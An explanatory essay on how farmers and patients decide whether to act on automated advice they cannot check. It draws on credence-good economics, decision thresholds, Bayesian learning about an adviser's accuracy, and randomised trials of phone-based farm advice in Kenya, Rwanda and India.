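# How nonexpert users act on automated advice they cannot verify

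## Why some advice cannot be checked by the people who use it

Automated advice is a recommendation or forecast that software produces or selects and that reaches its user without a human adviser judging the individual case. Examples include recorded calls telling farmers when to sow, a chatbot's reading of a patient's blood test, and text messages to parents about feeding a baby. Most of these farmers, patients and parents are nonexpert users, meaning that they must decide whether to act on the advice without the training or tools to judge it, and often they cannot judge it afterwards either.

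A farmer with one acre of rice gets a recorded call in July advising her to spread 50 kg of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, three weeks after transplanting. She follows the advice. In August the rain stops for a fortnight, and in November she harvests a quarter less than the year before. She cannot tell from the harvest why it fell. The dose may have been wrong for her soil, or the seed she bought from a new dealer that year may have been poor. It is also possible that the dose was right and the dry spell did the damage, in which case she would have lost even more without the urea.

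The farmer cannot easily check the advice, for three reasons. She lacks the expertise to tell a crop short of nitrogen from one short of water, which an agronomist walking the field in August could probably have done. She also has no test she can afford. A laboratory soil analysis might have settled the dose before she bought anything, but with one acre she will pay for it only if it costs little compared with the crop. Finally, she sees the result only months after applying the urea. In medicine the delay can last years, for instance when a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a mole.

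The harvest is also a noisy test of the advice. Suppose that harvests in her district are poor in three seasons out of ten when the dose is right, and in four out of ten when it is wrong. If she starts out thinking the advice is equally likely to be right or wrong, one poor harvest should raise her estimate that it was wrong from 50% to 57%, or 4 / (4 + 3). That gives her little reason to act, though she could learn more from many seasons of the same advice.

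Most importantly, the farmer cannot see how the same field would have done in the same season without the urea. She can make a rough comparison by leaving one strip unfertilised, but she loses some crop, and strips differ in soil and water. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine cannot leave part of the body untreated for comparison.

A remedy for one of these obstacles may do nothing for another. A cheap soil kit would help the rice farmer choose a dose next year, but she could not use it to find out what went wrong this year.

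### Credence goods

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, adding it to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification of search and experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, once they have drunk it. Darby and Karni's example of a credence quality was the benefit of having an appendix removed. That benefit depends on whether the appendix was diseased, which the patient has no ordinary way of finding out.

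Two definitions of credence goods have grown out of that paper, and the difference matters for advice. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use the one in which buyers can see the result but do not know what they needed. In their example of a car repair, if the mechanic replaces sound parts along with the broken one (overtreatment), the car runs and the owner never learns that part of the bill was unnecessary. If the mechanic does too little (undertreatment), the car still does not run, so the owner knows the repair failed. The other definition covers goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it.

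Fertiliser advice has both defects, which leaves the rice farmer worse placed than the car owner. She does not know what dose her field needed, and harvests vary so much for other reasons that she cannot tell whether the dose was too low.

Dulleck and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 936 participants to find out what protects buyers in this position. They varied four conditions:

- whether sellers had to provide a quality sufficient for the buyer's need (liability);
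- whether buyers could see which quality they had received (verifiability);
- whether buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before;
- whether buyers could choose among sellers.

Liability greatly affected the market's efficiency, while verifiability and reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. So customers' usual ways of protecting themselves were not very effective when they could not tell what they needed.

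It is unclear how far this applies to automated advice. The sellers in the experiment could profit by shortchanging the buyer. A government that sends free messages gains nothing from a wrong dose, and its errors are more likely to come from not knowing the farmer's field. The experiment fits commercial advice better. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) points out that farmers in India often turn to the dealers who sell them seed and chemicals, and whose sales depend on what they recommend. Some evidence from medicine also suggests that knowledge protects people. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may also differ from other people in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

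### Three kinds of service and who uses them

Automated advice reaches nonexperts mainly as one-way messages, as forecasts, and as chatbots that answer questions. The obstacles to checking differ somewhat between them.

One-way messages go out by text or recorded call, usually on a schedule, with the same content for everyone in a district or everyone growing a crop. Health programmes send similar messages to pregnant women and new parents. The government of the Indian state of Odisha runs one of the larger farm services, Ama Krushi (now called Krishi Samruddhi), which it designed with the non-profit Precision Development. Farmers get a weekly voice message and can ring an automated hotline for guidance from local agronomists. The service reached 1.4 million farmers in 2021 at $0.70 each per year and now serves close to 7 million at $0.15, according to *Customized digital advice can help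 farmers adapt and thrive*, a Devex column by the researchers who evaluated it, most of them affiliated with Precision Development. Serving 7 million farmers takes only slightly more staff than serving 1 million, they note, but a mistaken message would cost just as little to spread.

Forecasts predict an event and leave the decision to the user. The main recent example is forecasting the onset of the Indian monsoon, which tells farmers when they can safely sow. In 2024, a pilot sent forecasts of onset and total rainfall to 9.45 million farmers, according to *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by Precision Development (PxD). In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers an AI-based onset forecast four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, which worked with the ministry on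 it. India's weather service launched its own system in May 2026. It issues probabilities every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (administrative units smaller than a district) in 15 states and one union territory, according to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026).

A forecast is easier to check than a fertiliser dose in one respect, because anyone can see whether it rained. But if a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain by a certain date and none falls, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. A farmer who delayed sowing because of the forecast also does not know what an earlier crop would have yielded.

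Chatbots answer the user's own question, today mostly with a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI system that can respond to free-form text or speech. MahaVISTAAR, a farm chatbot in the Indian state of Maharashtra, takes questions by voice or text and answers from sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department. People downloaded it more than 3 million times in a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). According to the same article, the chatbot shows where its information comes from "so farmers know they can trust it". That conclusion seems too quick, because a citation helps a farmer who doubts whether the advice has any basis but doesn't show whether the advice suits her field.

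Other farm chatbots are smaller. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that one from the non-profit Digital Green has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries. Extension workers bring farming advice to farmers, traditionally by visiting them. The Indian government's Kisan e-Mitra has resolved 8.2 million queries, but those concern benefit payments rather than farming advice.

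Health chatbots have more users than any of these. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reported in July 2026 that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week. In the United States, 32% of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Most wanted a quick answer, and some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or getting care. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found people using chatbots to diagnose themselves and learn more about lab results. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. But an answer can feel helpful because it is clear, prompt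 and reassuring, and people who could not judge it when they received it may have no better way to judge it when surveyed.

These figures measure different things (farmers served, downloads, people who asked a question), and none measures how many people acted on the advice, but they show that the audience is very large. For many farmers, the alternative to automated advice is no expert advice. Pethe reports that there are about 1,150 farmers per public extension agent in India and 5,000 in Kenya, and that government agents reach only 10% of Indian farm households.

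### Reliance, overtrust and undertrust

Reliance means acting on advice, rather than saying that one trusts it. The distinction goes back to research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because other factors, such as a lack of time or the effort of using the system, also affect what people do. Cost can also keep people from following advice they trust completely. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer whose chatbot correctly identifies fall armyworm in her maize but recommends a spray that she cannot afford.

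For any one piece of advice and any one user there are four possibilities:

| | User follows the advice | User does not follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right for this user | Appropriate reliance | A missed benefit; undertrust if the user habitually ignores good advice |
| Advice is wrong for this user | Harm or waste; overtrust if the user follows more readily than the advice's accuracy warrants | The user appropriately declines |

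Appropriate reliance is the habit of following advice when it is right for one's case and not when it is wrong. Overtrust means following advice more often, or with more confidence, than its accuracy warrants. Undertrust means ignoring advice that is accurate enough to be worth following. Lee and See show the same contrast on a graph of user trust against system capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of capability "distrust" (here called undertrust), which leads to disuse.

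They also require that trust vary with what the system is good at. A farmer might reasonably trust a chatbot to identify the insect eating her maize but doubt its advice on how much fertiliser her soil needs. If she trusts it equally on both, her trust may be about right on average but too low for the insect and too high for the fertiliser.

A single bad outcome does not demonstrate overtrust. Someone who follows a service that is right nine times out of ten will sometimes get a bad result, but following it is still sensible unless the rare errors do great harm. If advice is right with probability p, following it is better on average than ignoring it when p times the gain from right advice exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from wrong advice. At p = 0.7, a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong does better on average by following the service as long as the loss is less than about 2.3 times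 the gain.

Adoption, the share of people who take up a recommended practice, does not show whether people follow advice only when it is right for them. For example, three villages might each have 100 farmers, with a recommended dose that is right for 70 of them and wrong for the other 30. In the first village, only the 70 farmers it suits follow the recommendation, so all 100 make the right choice. In the second, 70 farmers also follow it, but regardless of whether it suits them. On average, 49 of them benefit and 21 use the wrong dose, while 21 of the 30 who decline miss out and 9 are right to decline, so only 58 farmers make the right choice. In the third, everyone follows it, and 70 make the right choice. Adoption is the same in the first two villages and highest in the third, where 30 farmers use the wrong dose.

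Reports on real services often omit the comparison needed to tell whether the advice helped. Agri Times' *Government Pilots AI-Based Local Monsoon Forecasting to Aid Kharif Sowing* (kharif is the monsoon cropping season) reports that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions after the 2025 monsoon forecasts, and presents this as showing that the forecasts were useful in practice. The figure is evidence that farmers relied on the forecasts, but whether they gained depends on how their crops did compared with what they would otherwise have planted.

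### How trials measure effects

No individual farmer can see that comparison, but researchers can estimate it for a group. In a randomised trial, they offer a service to people chosen at random and compare them with people who were not chosen. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in whether they were offered the service. When neighbours are likely to pass the advice on, researchers often run a cluster-randomised trial, in which they assign whole villages or clinics instead of individuals.

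Results come in several units. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an increase from 20% to about 23% of farmers using a practice. A standard-deviation effect is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual results. If yields have a standard deviation of 400 kg per hectare, an effect of 0.1 means 40 kg per hectare.

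All of these describe groups. A service can raise the average yield while lowering yields for farmers on unusual soil, and a farmer in the trial cannot tell from her own harvest whether the service lowered hers.

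## Theory: what users can learn about an adviser from results

A user who cannot check a piece of advice can still decide sensibly whether to follow it if she knows roughly how often the adviser is right and what she stands to gain or lose. Given those, the decision takes one line of algebra. Learning how often the adviser is right is much harder, and some users would not see enough results in a lifetime to do it.

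### The action threshold

As noted earlier, following advice pays on average when its probability of being right, p, times the user's gain if it is right, G, exceeds (1 − p) times her loss if it is wrong, L. Rearranged, the condition is

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is her action threshold. It is 50% when the gain and loss are equal and approaches 100% as the loss grows relative to the gain.

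For example, suppose a phone service advises a maize farmer to sow her whole field two weeks early. If the advice is right, she earns $200 more than usual. If it is wrong, the seedlings die and she loses $600 of maize. She has no savings, so she also has to sell the ox she ploughs with, which costs her another $900 over the next few years. With G = 200 and L = 1,500, her threshold is 1,500/1,700, or about 88%. If the service is right 80% of the time, following it would lose her $140 a season on average. She is right to refuse, though someone who looked only at adoption might call her refusal undertrust.

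The threshold depends on her circumstances as well as on the advice:

| Her situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No savings | $200 | $1,500 | 88% |
| Enough savings to keep the ox | $200 | $600 | 75% |
| The same savings, plus insurance that costs $40 and pays $400 if the crop fails | $160 | $240 | 60% |
| Tries the advice on a tenth of the field | $20 | $60 | 75% |
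| Tries it on a tenth, then sows the whole field early next season if it worked | $220 | $60 | 21% |

The insurance helps only if it covers this kind of failure. A policy that pays out when the rains fail would pay nothing if the rains were normal and the advice was wrong. A small plot shrinks the gain along with the loss, so in this example it lowers the threshold only because a $60 loss does not force her to sell the ox. The big fall, to 21%, comes from being able to use the result next year. That figure assumes that one season on a small plot is enough to show whether the advice is right.

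Doctors use the same rule to decide how probable a disease must be before they treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same as L/(G + L), with B for G and H for L. The paper also adds a weight for how much the patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease, so two patients with the same odds can reasonably choose differently. Thresholds in medicine vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

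The malaria case matters because people often assume that ignoring doubtful advice is safe, when that depends on what else the user can rely on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that ignoring it is the safer choice for community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That seems right for her, but for a parent with a feverish child and no clinic within reach, ignoring correct advice may be as harmful as following wrong advice.

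### Learning how often an adviser is right

The threshold is of little use to someone who doesn't know p. She can try to learn p from results, using Bayes' rule to work out how much each result should change her prior belief (what she expected beforehand).

Suppose an adviser is either good (right 70% of the time) or no better than a coin toss (right 50% of the time). Whenever the advice proves right, the user should multiply her odds that the adviser is good by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Whenever it proves wrong, she should multiply them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If she starts at even odds, a first success raises her probability that the adviser is good to 58%, while a first failure lowers it to 38%.

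If the adviser is good, she will need about 36 clear outcomes on average to reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, which takes 18 years at two seasons a year. Nine successes in a row would be enough, but a good adviser achieves that only about one time in 25. More often, there are failures along the way, and each one lowers the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so each outcome from a good adviser adds 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082 on average. She needs a total of ln 19 = 2.94, and 2.94 / 0.082 is about 36.

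The 0.082 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data separate two hypotheses. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) uses the same quantity to calculate how long a learner takes to recognise an unsafe option. *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012) gives the general approximation for the number of observations needed, including correction terms that the calculation above omits.

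Eighteen years is optimistic because it assumes that the farmer can tell after each season whether the advice was right. The rice farmer described earlier could not. With her chances of a poor harvest (30% with the right dose, 40% with the wrong one), the same calculation gives about 136 harvests. The 18-year estimate also assumes that the adviser stays the same, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot many times in that period.

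Farmers could learn faster by pooling their results. Thirty-six farmers who each had a clear outcome would collect as many in one season as one farmer gets in 18 years. These results would be less informative than 36 independent ones, because a single dry spell would affect all their fields. The operator of a service is much better placed to pool results than any of its users.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each did 30 tasks with a simulated AI assistant and were told after each task whether the AI had been right. Their stated beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, found that 67% of stated beliefs did not change at all after feedback, while those that did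 change moved by nearly the full Bayesian amount. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect rounding, and looking only at the answers that changed makes people seem more responsive than they are. Still, the average is probably a poor description of how individuals updated their beliefs.

Feedback seems to matter a lot for learning about an adviser. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned over repeated trials to interpret an AI's confidence, even when the experimenters had inverted it so that high confidence meant low accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants got no explicit feedback and, in aggregate, showed no sign of learning over time. Most users of farm and health advice are closer to the second situation.

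### Rare errors and hard questions

A user may never see the errors that matter most. If one answer in 200 is dangerous, about 61% of users who ask 100 questions will get no dangerous answers (0.995 to the power of 100). If a user starts out thinking that the service is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to give one dangerous answer in 200, then 100 safe answers should raise her confidence that it is perfectly safe only from 50% to 62%.

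Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut for this problem called the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if n patients have taken a drug and none has had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. By the same rule, 100 answers without a dangerous error rule out only dangerous-error rates above about 3%, six times the rate in the example. Ruling out rates above one in 200 would take about 600 such answers. Even these figures assume that the user would recognise a dangerous answer.

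If one in 200 of a service's answers is dangerous, the threshold rule implies that following every answer is still beneficial on average unless a dangerous answer does more than 199 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The difference will rarely be that large for planting advice, but it could be for advice about a child's medicine. At this rate, a service that answers a million questions gives 5,000 dangerous answers, even if most of its users see no sign of a problem.

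The questions whose answers a nonexpert can check are mostly easy, and a good record on easy questions is weak evidence about hard ones. Suppose that a good adviser gets 98% of easy questions right and a poor one 95%, while on hard questions the good adviser gets 80% right and the poor one 40%. Twenty correct easy answers in a row should raise a user's confidence that the adviser is good from 50% to 65%. A single correct hard answer should raise it from 50% to 67%.

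People also carry trust from one kind of question to another. In the first study by Biswas and colleagues, participants switched between grammar correction, travel planning and questions about pictures, and the AI's accuracy varied by task. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Some carry-over is reasonable if accuracy on one task is evidence about accuracy on another, but it can mislead someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter and then asks it about a drug interaction.

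### The seaweed farmers

So far we have assumed that the user knows which results to look at. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) models what happens when people don't. A farmer makes many choices that might affect the yield, and tracking each one takes effort. If she thinks a choice probably doesn't matter, she won't track it, so she never sees the evidence that it does. Her mistake can last indefinitely, and her loss can be far greater than the effort of paying attention would have been.

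They tested this with seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest about five weeks later. In a survey of 489 farmers, nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not state the size of their pods, and 87% would not guess the best size.

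The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers. For 65 of them, field staff sorted the farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, the staff planted pods of set weights and also compared two spacings. The farmers were present and helped with the planting and weighing.

The farmers already tracked spacing, and theirs was close to optimal. For 80% of them, 15 cm worked better than 20 cm, and most already used about 15 cm. But their pod sizes left room for improvement. If each farmer had switched from his average pod size to the best size he already used, income would have risen by a median of 7%, and the trials of set weights suggested a gain of 38%. These figures are predictions from trial yields that assume prices and other methods would stay the same, and nobody measured the farmers' incomes afterwards.

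Taking part in the trial had no significant effect on the pod sizes farmers used next. Field staff then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, showing which size had yielded most. About two months later, the share who reported changing a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to a control group, in which about 11% reported a change. Their pods were about 7 g heavier relative to the control group's, on a baseline average of 106 g.

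The evidence that farmers changed their pod sizes is fairly weak. The 7 g effect is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant even at that level when the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The difference between pod sizes before and after farmers received the table is statistically clearer, but every farmer in the trial received it, so the study cannot fully separate the table's effect from a delayed effect of the trial. Hanna and colleagues also acknowledge that farmers who knew a summary was coming had less reason to study the raw results. The survey finding seems more solid. Farmers with 18 years' experience could not state their pod size, even though they set it every few weeks and it strongly affected their yields.

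Users can't easily learn from experience which advice to trust if they don't keep track of how they followed it and in what conditions. A farmer who doesn't record when she applied fertiliser, or how wet the soil was, can't work out why the advice failed. Hanna and colleagues suggest that farmers sometimes take up fertiliser after a demonstration and then drop it for a similar reason. In their explanation, the farmers see that fertiliser is profitable but don't notice how the demonstrator applied it, and they give up when their own yields are disappointing.

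### Predictions for the evidence

The models' first prediction is that real users will react strongly to early outcomes. A prior belief can be represented as a number of imaginary past results. If someone expects a service to be right 70% of the time and her belief is worth only two results, one failure should lower her estimate to 47%. If her belief is worth 50 results, the same failure should lower it only to 69%. So a service that launches in an unlucky year may lose many users who are behaving reasonably.

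Lucky runs should lead some users to trust an adviser too much. If a million people each get advice decided by independent coin tosses, about 31,000 will see it be correct five times in a row, and by the calculation above each of them should be 84% confident that the adviser is good. They have reasoned correctly from unrepresentative evidence. A user who also takes a clean record on everyday questions as proof that the adviser doesn't make rare errors is concluding more than the evidence supports.

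Undertrust should last longer than overtrust when people see results only if they follow the advice. A user who underrates a service stops using it and never gets the results that would change her mind, whereas a user who overrates it keeps using it and discovers her mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who keep using an option they doubt, but less often. The effect should be weaker for weather forecasts, because a farmer who ignored the forecast can still see whether it rained.

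People may also abandon a service over errors that are visible but harmless. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI as they would a person, so a silly mistake looks like strong evidence of incompetence. They showed parents mistaken answers from a parenting chatbot that usually gave highly useful ones. The mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the less understandable mistakes, and 39% of parents then chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable mistakes.

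It is unclear how general this is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either easy or hard ones. Their bids to use the tool fell from $0.27 after one error in ten diagrams to $0.21 after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Perhaps people take an answer about baby food as a sign that a chatbot hasn't understood the question at all, but don't see a botched simple diagram that way.

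All of these models leave out social pressure and the authority of the source. A farmer may sow when her neighbours do because they share labour, or because failing along with everyone else is less embarrassing than failing alone. She may follow a ministry's message because she doesn't want to offend the officer who handles her subsidy. High reliance in a trial is therefore not enough to show that users believed the advice was accurate. Authority does not always increase reliance, however. Only about 10% of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of the government, a non-profit or a friend, while about 40% said they would after seeing results from other plots.

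## Randomised trials of farm advice sent by phone

Researchers have run enough randomised trials of farm advice sent by phone to say that most farmers don't act on it. A good message changes what a few farmers in every hundred buy, but it costs so little to send that it can still be worthwhile.

### Six text-message programmes in Kenya and Rwanda

The best evidence comes from *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), which combines six experiments with about 128,000 maize farmers in total. A Kenyan public research agency ran one of the programmes, two non-profits (Innovations for Poverty Action and PxD) jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that supplies farmers on credit, ran three. All six sent messages encouraging farmers to use agricultural lime, a cheap ground rock that makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended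 particular fertilisers. Only about a third of farmers who got no messages recognised lime as a remedy for acidic soil.

For lime and fertiliser, the researchers counted purchases instead of relying on what farmers said they had done. One Acre Fund had records of its customers' orders. In the other programmes, all farmers received discount coupons, whether or not they got the messages, and local shops recorded who redeemed them.

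Getting the messages multiplied a farmer's odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.29). That would raise the share of farmers using a rare input from 3% to about 3.6%, or a common one from 30% to about 34%. Across the six programmes, about two more farmers in every hundred followed a recommendation. The odds ratio was 1.19 for lime alone and 1.27 for the recommended fertilisers.

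The effect on lime use looked larger in survey answers than in purchase records. In one programme, researchers checked the answers of farmers who said they had used lime but had not redeemed a coupon. Of those who named a shop, 17% named one that had not stocked lime that season, compared with 9% of farmers whose answers matched the records. Some farmers probably did buy lime elsewhere, but others seem to have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

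The organisations tried several ways of making the messages more persuasive, and only repetition clearly helped. Each additional text raised the odds of buying lime by 3% to 5% on average, but the gain came from the second text, and further texts had no significant benefit. Farmers who received details about local soil acidity learned more about lime than those who got general messages, but were not significantly more likely to buy it. It made little difference whether a message stressed higher yields, compared the farmer with others or urged her to order immediately. Addressing "your family" instead of "you" slightly reduced lime purchases. In one programme, field officers also phoned some farmers, who could ask questions about the texts. The calls made more farmers aware of lime but did not significantly increase the number who followed the advice. When the programme only offered a call,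 13% of farmers asked for one.

The effect mostly faded when the messages stopped. In the next season, the odds ratios were 1.06 for lime and 1.08 for fertiliser, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Farmers who got messages again in the second season kept buying more lime than the control group, with an odds ratio of 1.29.

This would be surprising if the messages worked only by teaching farmers something, because a farmer who learns that lime treats acidic soil should still know it a year later without a second message. The messages also had about the same effect on farmers who already knew the products as on those who didn't. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that the texts worked partly by reminding farmers of the decision at the right time. Another possibility is that farmers tried lime, saw no benefit and gave up, but then a second season of messages should have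 worked less well than the first, and there is no sign that it did.

These farmers don't seem much like the learner described earlier, who updates her estimate of an adviser's accuracy after each result. Many of them may never have formed an estimate. An organisation they knew reminded them about a cheap product, and a few of them bought it.

### Why a small effect can be worth paying for

Each text message cost the medium-sized programmes about 1 cent, and would cost about 0.1 cents in bulk. At 1 cent per message, Fabregas and colleagues estimate that three messages about lime cost about $1.50 for each additional farmer who tries it. Field days in western Kenya, at which farmers visited test plots, cost $38 to $46 per additional farmer.

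The benefit per farmer is also small. The messages led to about 1.2 kg more lime per farmer, averaged over everyone who got them. The researchers value 10 kg at about $2.10 in extra profit, so the gain is about 25 cents per farmer, and the messages cost 3 cents. When they include bulk prices and fertiliser advice, they estimate benefits of up to 46 times the cost.

These ratios leave out the fixed cost of designing and managing a programme, which matters less as the number of farmers grows. They also depend on yields from agronomic trials, because nobody measured the harvests of the farmers who got the texts. But even if the profit from lime were only a quarter of the estimate, three messages at 1 cent each would still earn back their cost. The calculation is a good reason for a ministry to send the messages, but it gives an individual farmer little reason to care whether she gets them.

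People connected with PxD did much of the research on these services, which is a reason for caution. Kremer is on PxD's board, and PxD partly funded the study. This would be a greater concern if the results depended on interviews instead of purchase records.

### A voice service for cotton farmers

In *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2020) tested Avaaj Otalo, a phone service in the Indian state of Gujarat that let farmers describe their problems more fully than text messages allow. It sent them a recorded call each week about weather, pests and crops. They could also ring a free line and record a question, which agronomists answered with a recorded message. Only the weekly calls count as automated advice, because a person considered each farmer's question.

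The trial included 1,200 cotton-growing households in 40 villages. A scratch-card lottery gave 400 households the service, another 400 the service plus one training session a year, and the remaining 400 neither. The researchers interviewed the households at the start, after one year and after two. The yearly session rarely changed the results, so most of the analysis combines the two groups that had the service.

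By the end, nearly 90% of farmers had called the service, 40% had asked a question, and the average farmer had spent about seven hours on it, including time listening to the weekly calls. Their trust in advice by mobile phone rose from nearly 0 to more than 6 on a 10-point scale, but their knowledge of farming hardly changed, so they were not much better able to judge the advice. On a test of 44 basic farming questions, they scored less than half a question higher than the control group, which had averaged 14 at the start.

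The farmers may have had good reasons to trust the service, such as agronomists who answered their questions sensibly. But the amount they would pay for it had risen much less than their stated trust. When the researchers offered nine-month subscriptions at the end of the trial, farmers who had received the service for two years bid about $1.50 on average, compared with about $1.20 in the control group. Each subscription cost about $7 to provide.

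The service changed some of what farmers bought. The shares using a recommended cotton seed and a recommended insecticide each rose by 6 percentage points. An index of recommended inputs for cotton rose by 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers found no clear change for wheat or cumin, or in overall pesticide and fertiliser choices. They warn that the effects on inputs are no longer statistically significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

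Farmers with the service spent about $30 a year more on inputs, an increase of 8%, mainly on seeds and irrigation. With two years of data on 1,200 households, researchers could not tell whether the farmers recovered this money. The estimated effect on cotton yields was 3 kg per acre, on an average of 695 kg, with a standard error of 14 kg. The trial could reliably detect only effects of at least about 11.5% on cotton yields and 17.5% on profits. A single farmer looking at her own field had far less evidence for judging whether following the advice was profitable.

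*'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, a draft paper on the same trial (Cole and Fernando, 2016), reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin, and by 8.6% for cotton among farmers who also got reminders to use the service. The published version finds no systematic evidence of higher yields.

### Dealers and neighbours

New advice partly replaces whatever farmers relied on before. In the Gujarat trial, farmers with the service relied less on input dealers when choosing cotton pesticides. This was probably an improvement. Cole and Fernando had checked 36 dealerships near the study area and found that dealers rarely adapted their advice to the farmer's pest problem and often recommended pesticides that no longer worked. But by the end of the trial, farmers with the service were consulting dealers about cotton fertiliser slightly more than the control group was.

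*Seeking the treated* (Fernando, 2021), a study of the same trial, estimates that treated farmers' use of advice from other farmers also fell, by 0.14 standard deviations. This should help if the service is better informed than their neighbours. But it could also make the service's errors harder to catch, because asking a neighbour who tried the same seed last year is one of the few ways a farmer can check the advice.

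Advice can reach people who never signed up for it. Cole and Fernando interviewed 1,114 acquaintances of the farmers in the trial and found that those with more contacts who had the service lost less cotton to pests. They didn't find a matching change in their pesticide use, so it is unclear how the advice would have helped. The evidence from Rwanda is a little stronger because One Acre Fund randomly left some members of farmer groups out of its messaging. According to Fabregas and colleagues, these members had 14% higher odds of buying lime than farmers in groups where nobody got messages. Other tests in One Acre Fund's programmes gave less consistent results. If advice does spread this way, mistaken advice presumably spreads too, and an operator sending a correction has no list of the people who heard the advice second-hand.

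### Trials that found little or no effect

Fafchamps and Minten (2012) ran one of the earlier trials, reported in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*. They tested Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that texted market prices, weather information and crop advice to farmers in Maharashtra. The trial covered 933 farmers in 100 villages, according to J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*. Farmers with the service said it influenced a number of their decisions, and they made small changes in where they sold their crops and how they graded them. But on average they did not get significantly better prices, add significantly more value to their crops or lose significantly less to rainstorms, and they were not significantly more likely to change crop varieties.

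Trial size is probably part of the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 3% to 3.6%, researchers would need well over 10,000 farmers in each group. Most trials are much smaller than that, so many will find no significant effect even if the messages work. The smallest of the six East African experiments had 773 farmers, and its odds ratio for lime was 0.87, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.42. That result is compatible with the pooled estimate, but someone who saw only that experiment might conclude that the messages had failed. Fabregas and colleagues could not rule out that all six programmes had the same effect on the odds.

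Chance may also explain why two trials of the same text messages with Kenyan sugarcane farmers had different results. Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan (2019) report in *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* that the messages raised yields by 11.5% in the first trial but had no significant effect in the follow-up.

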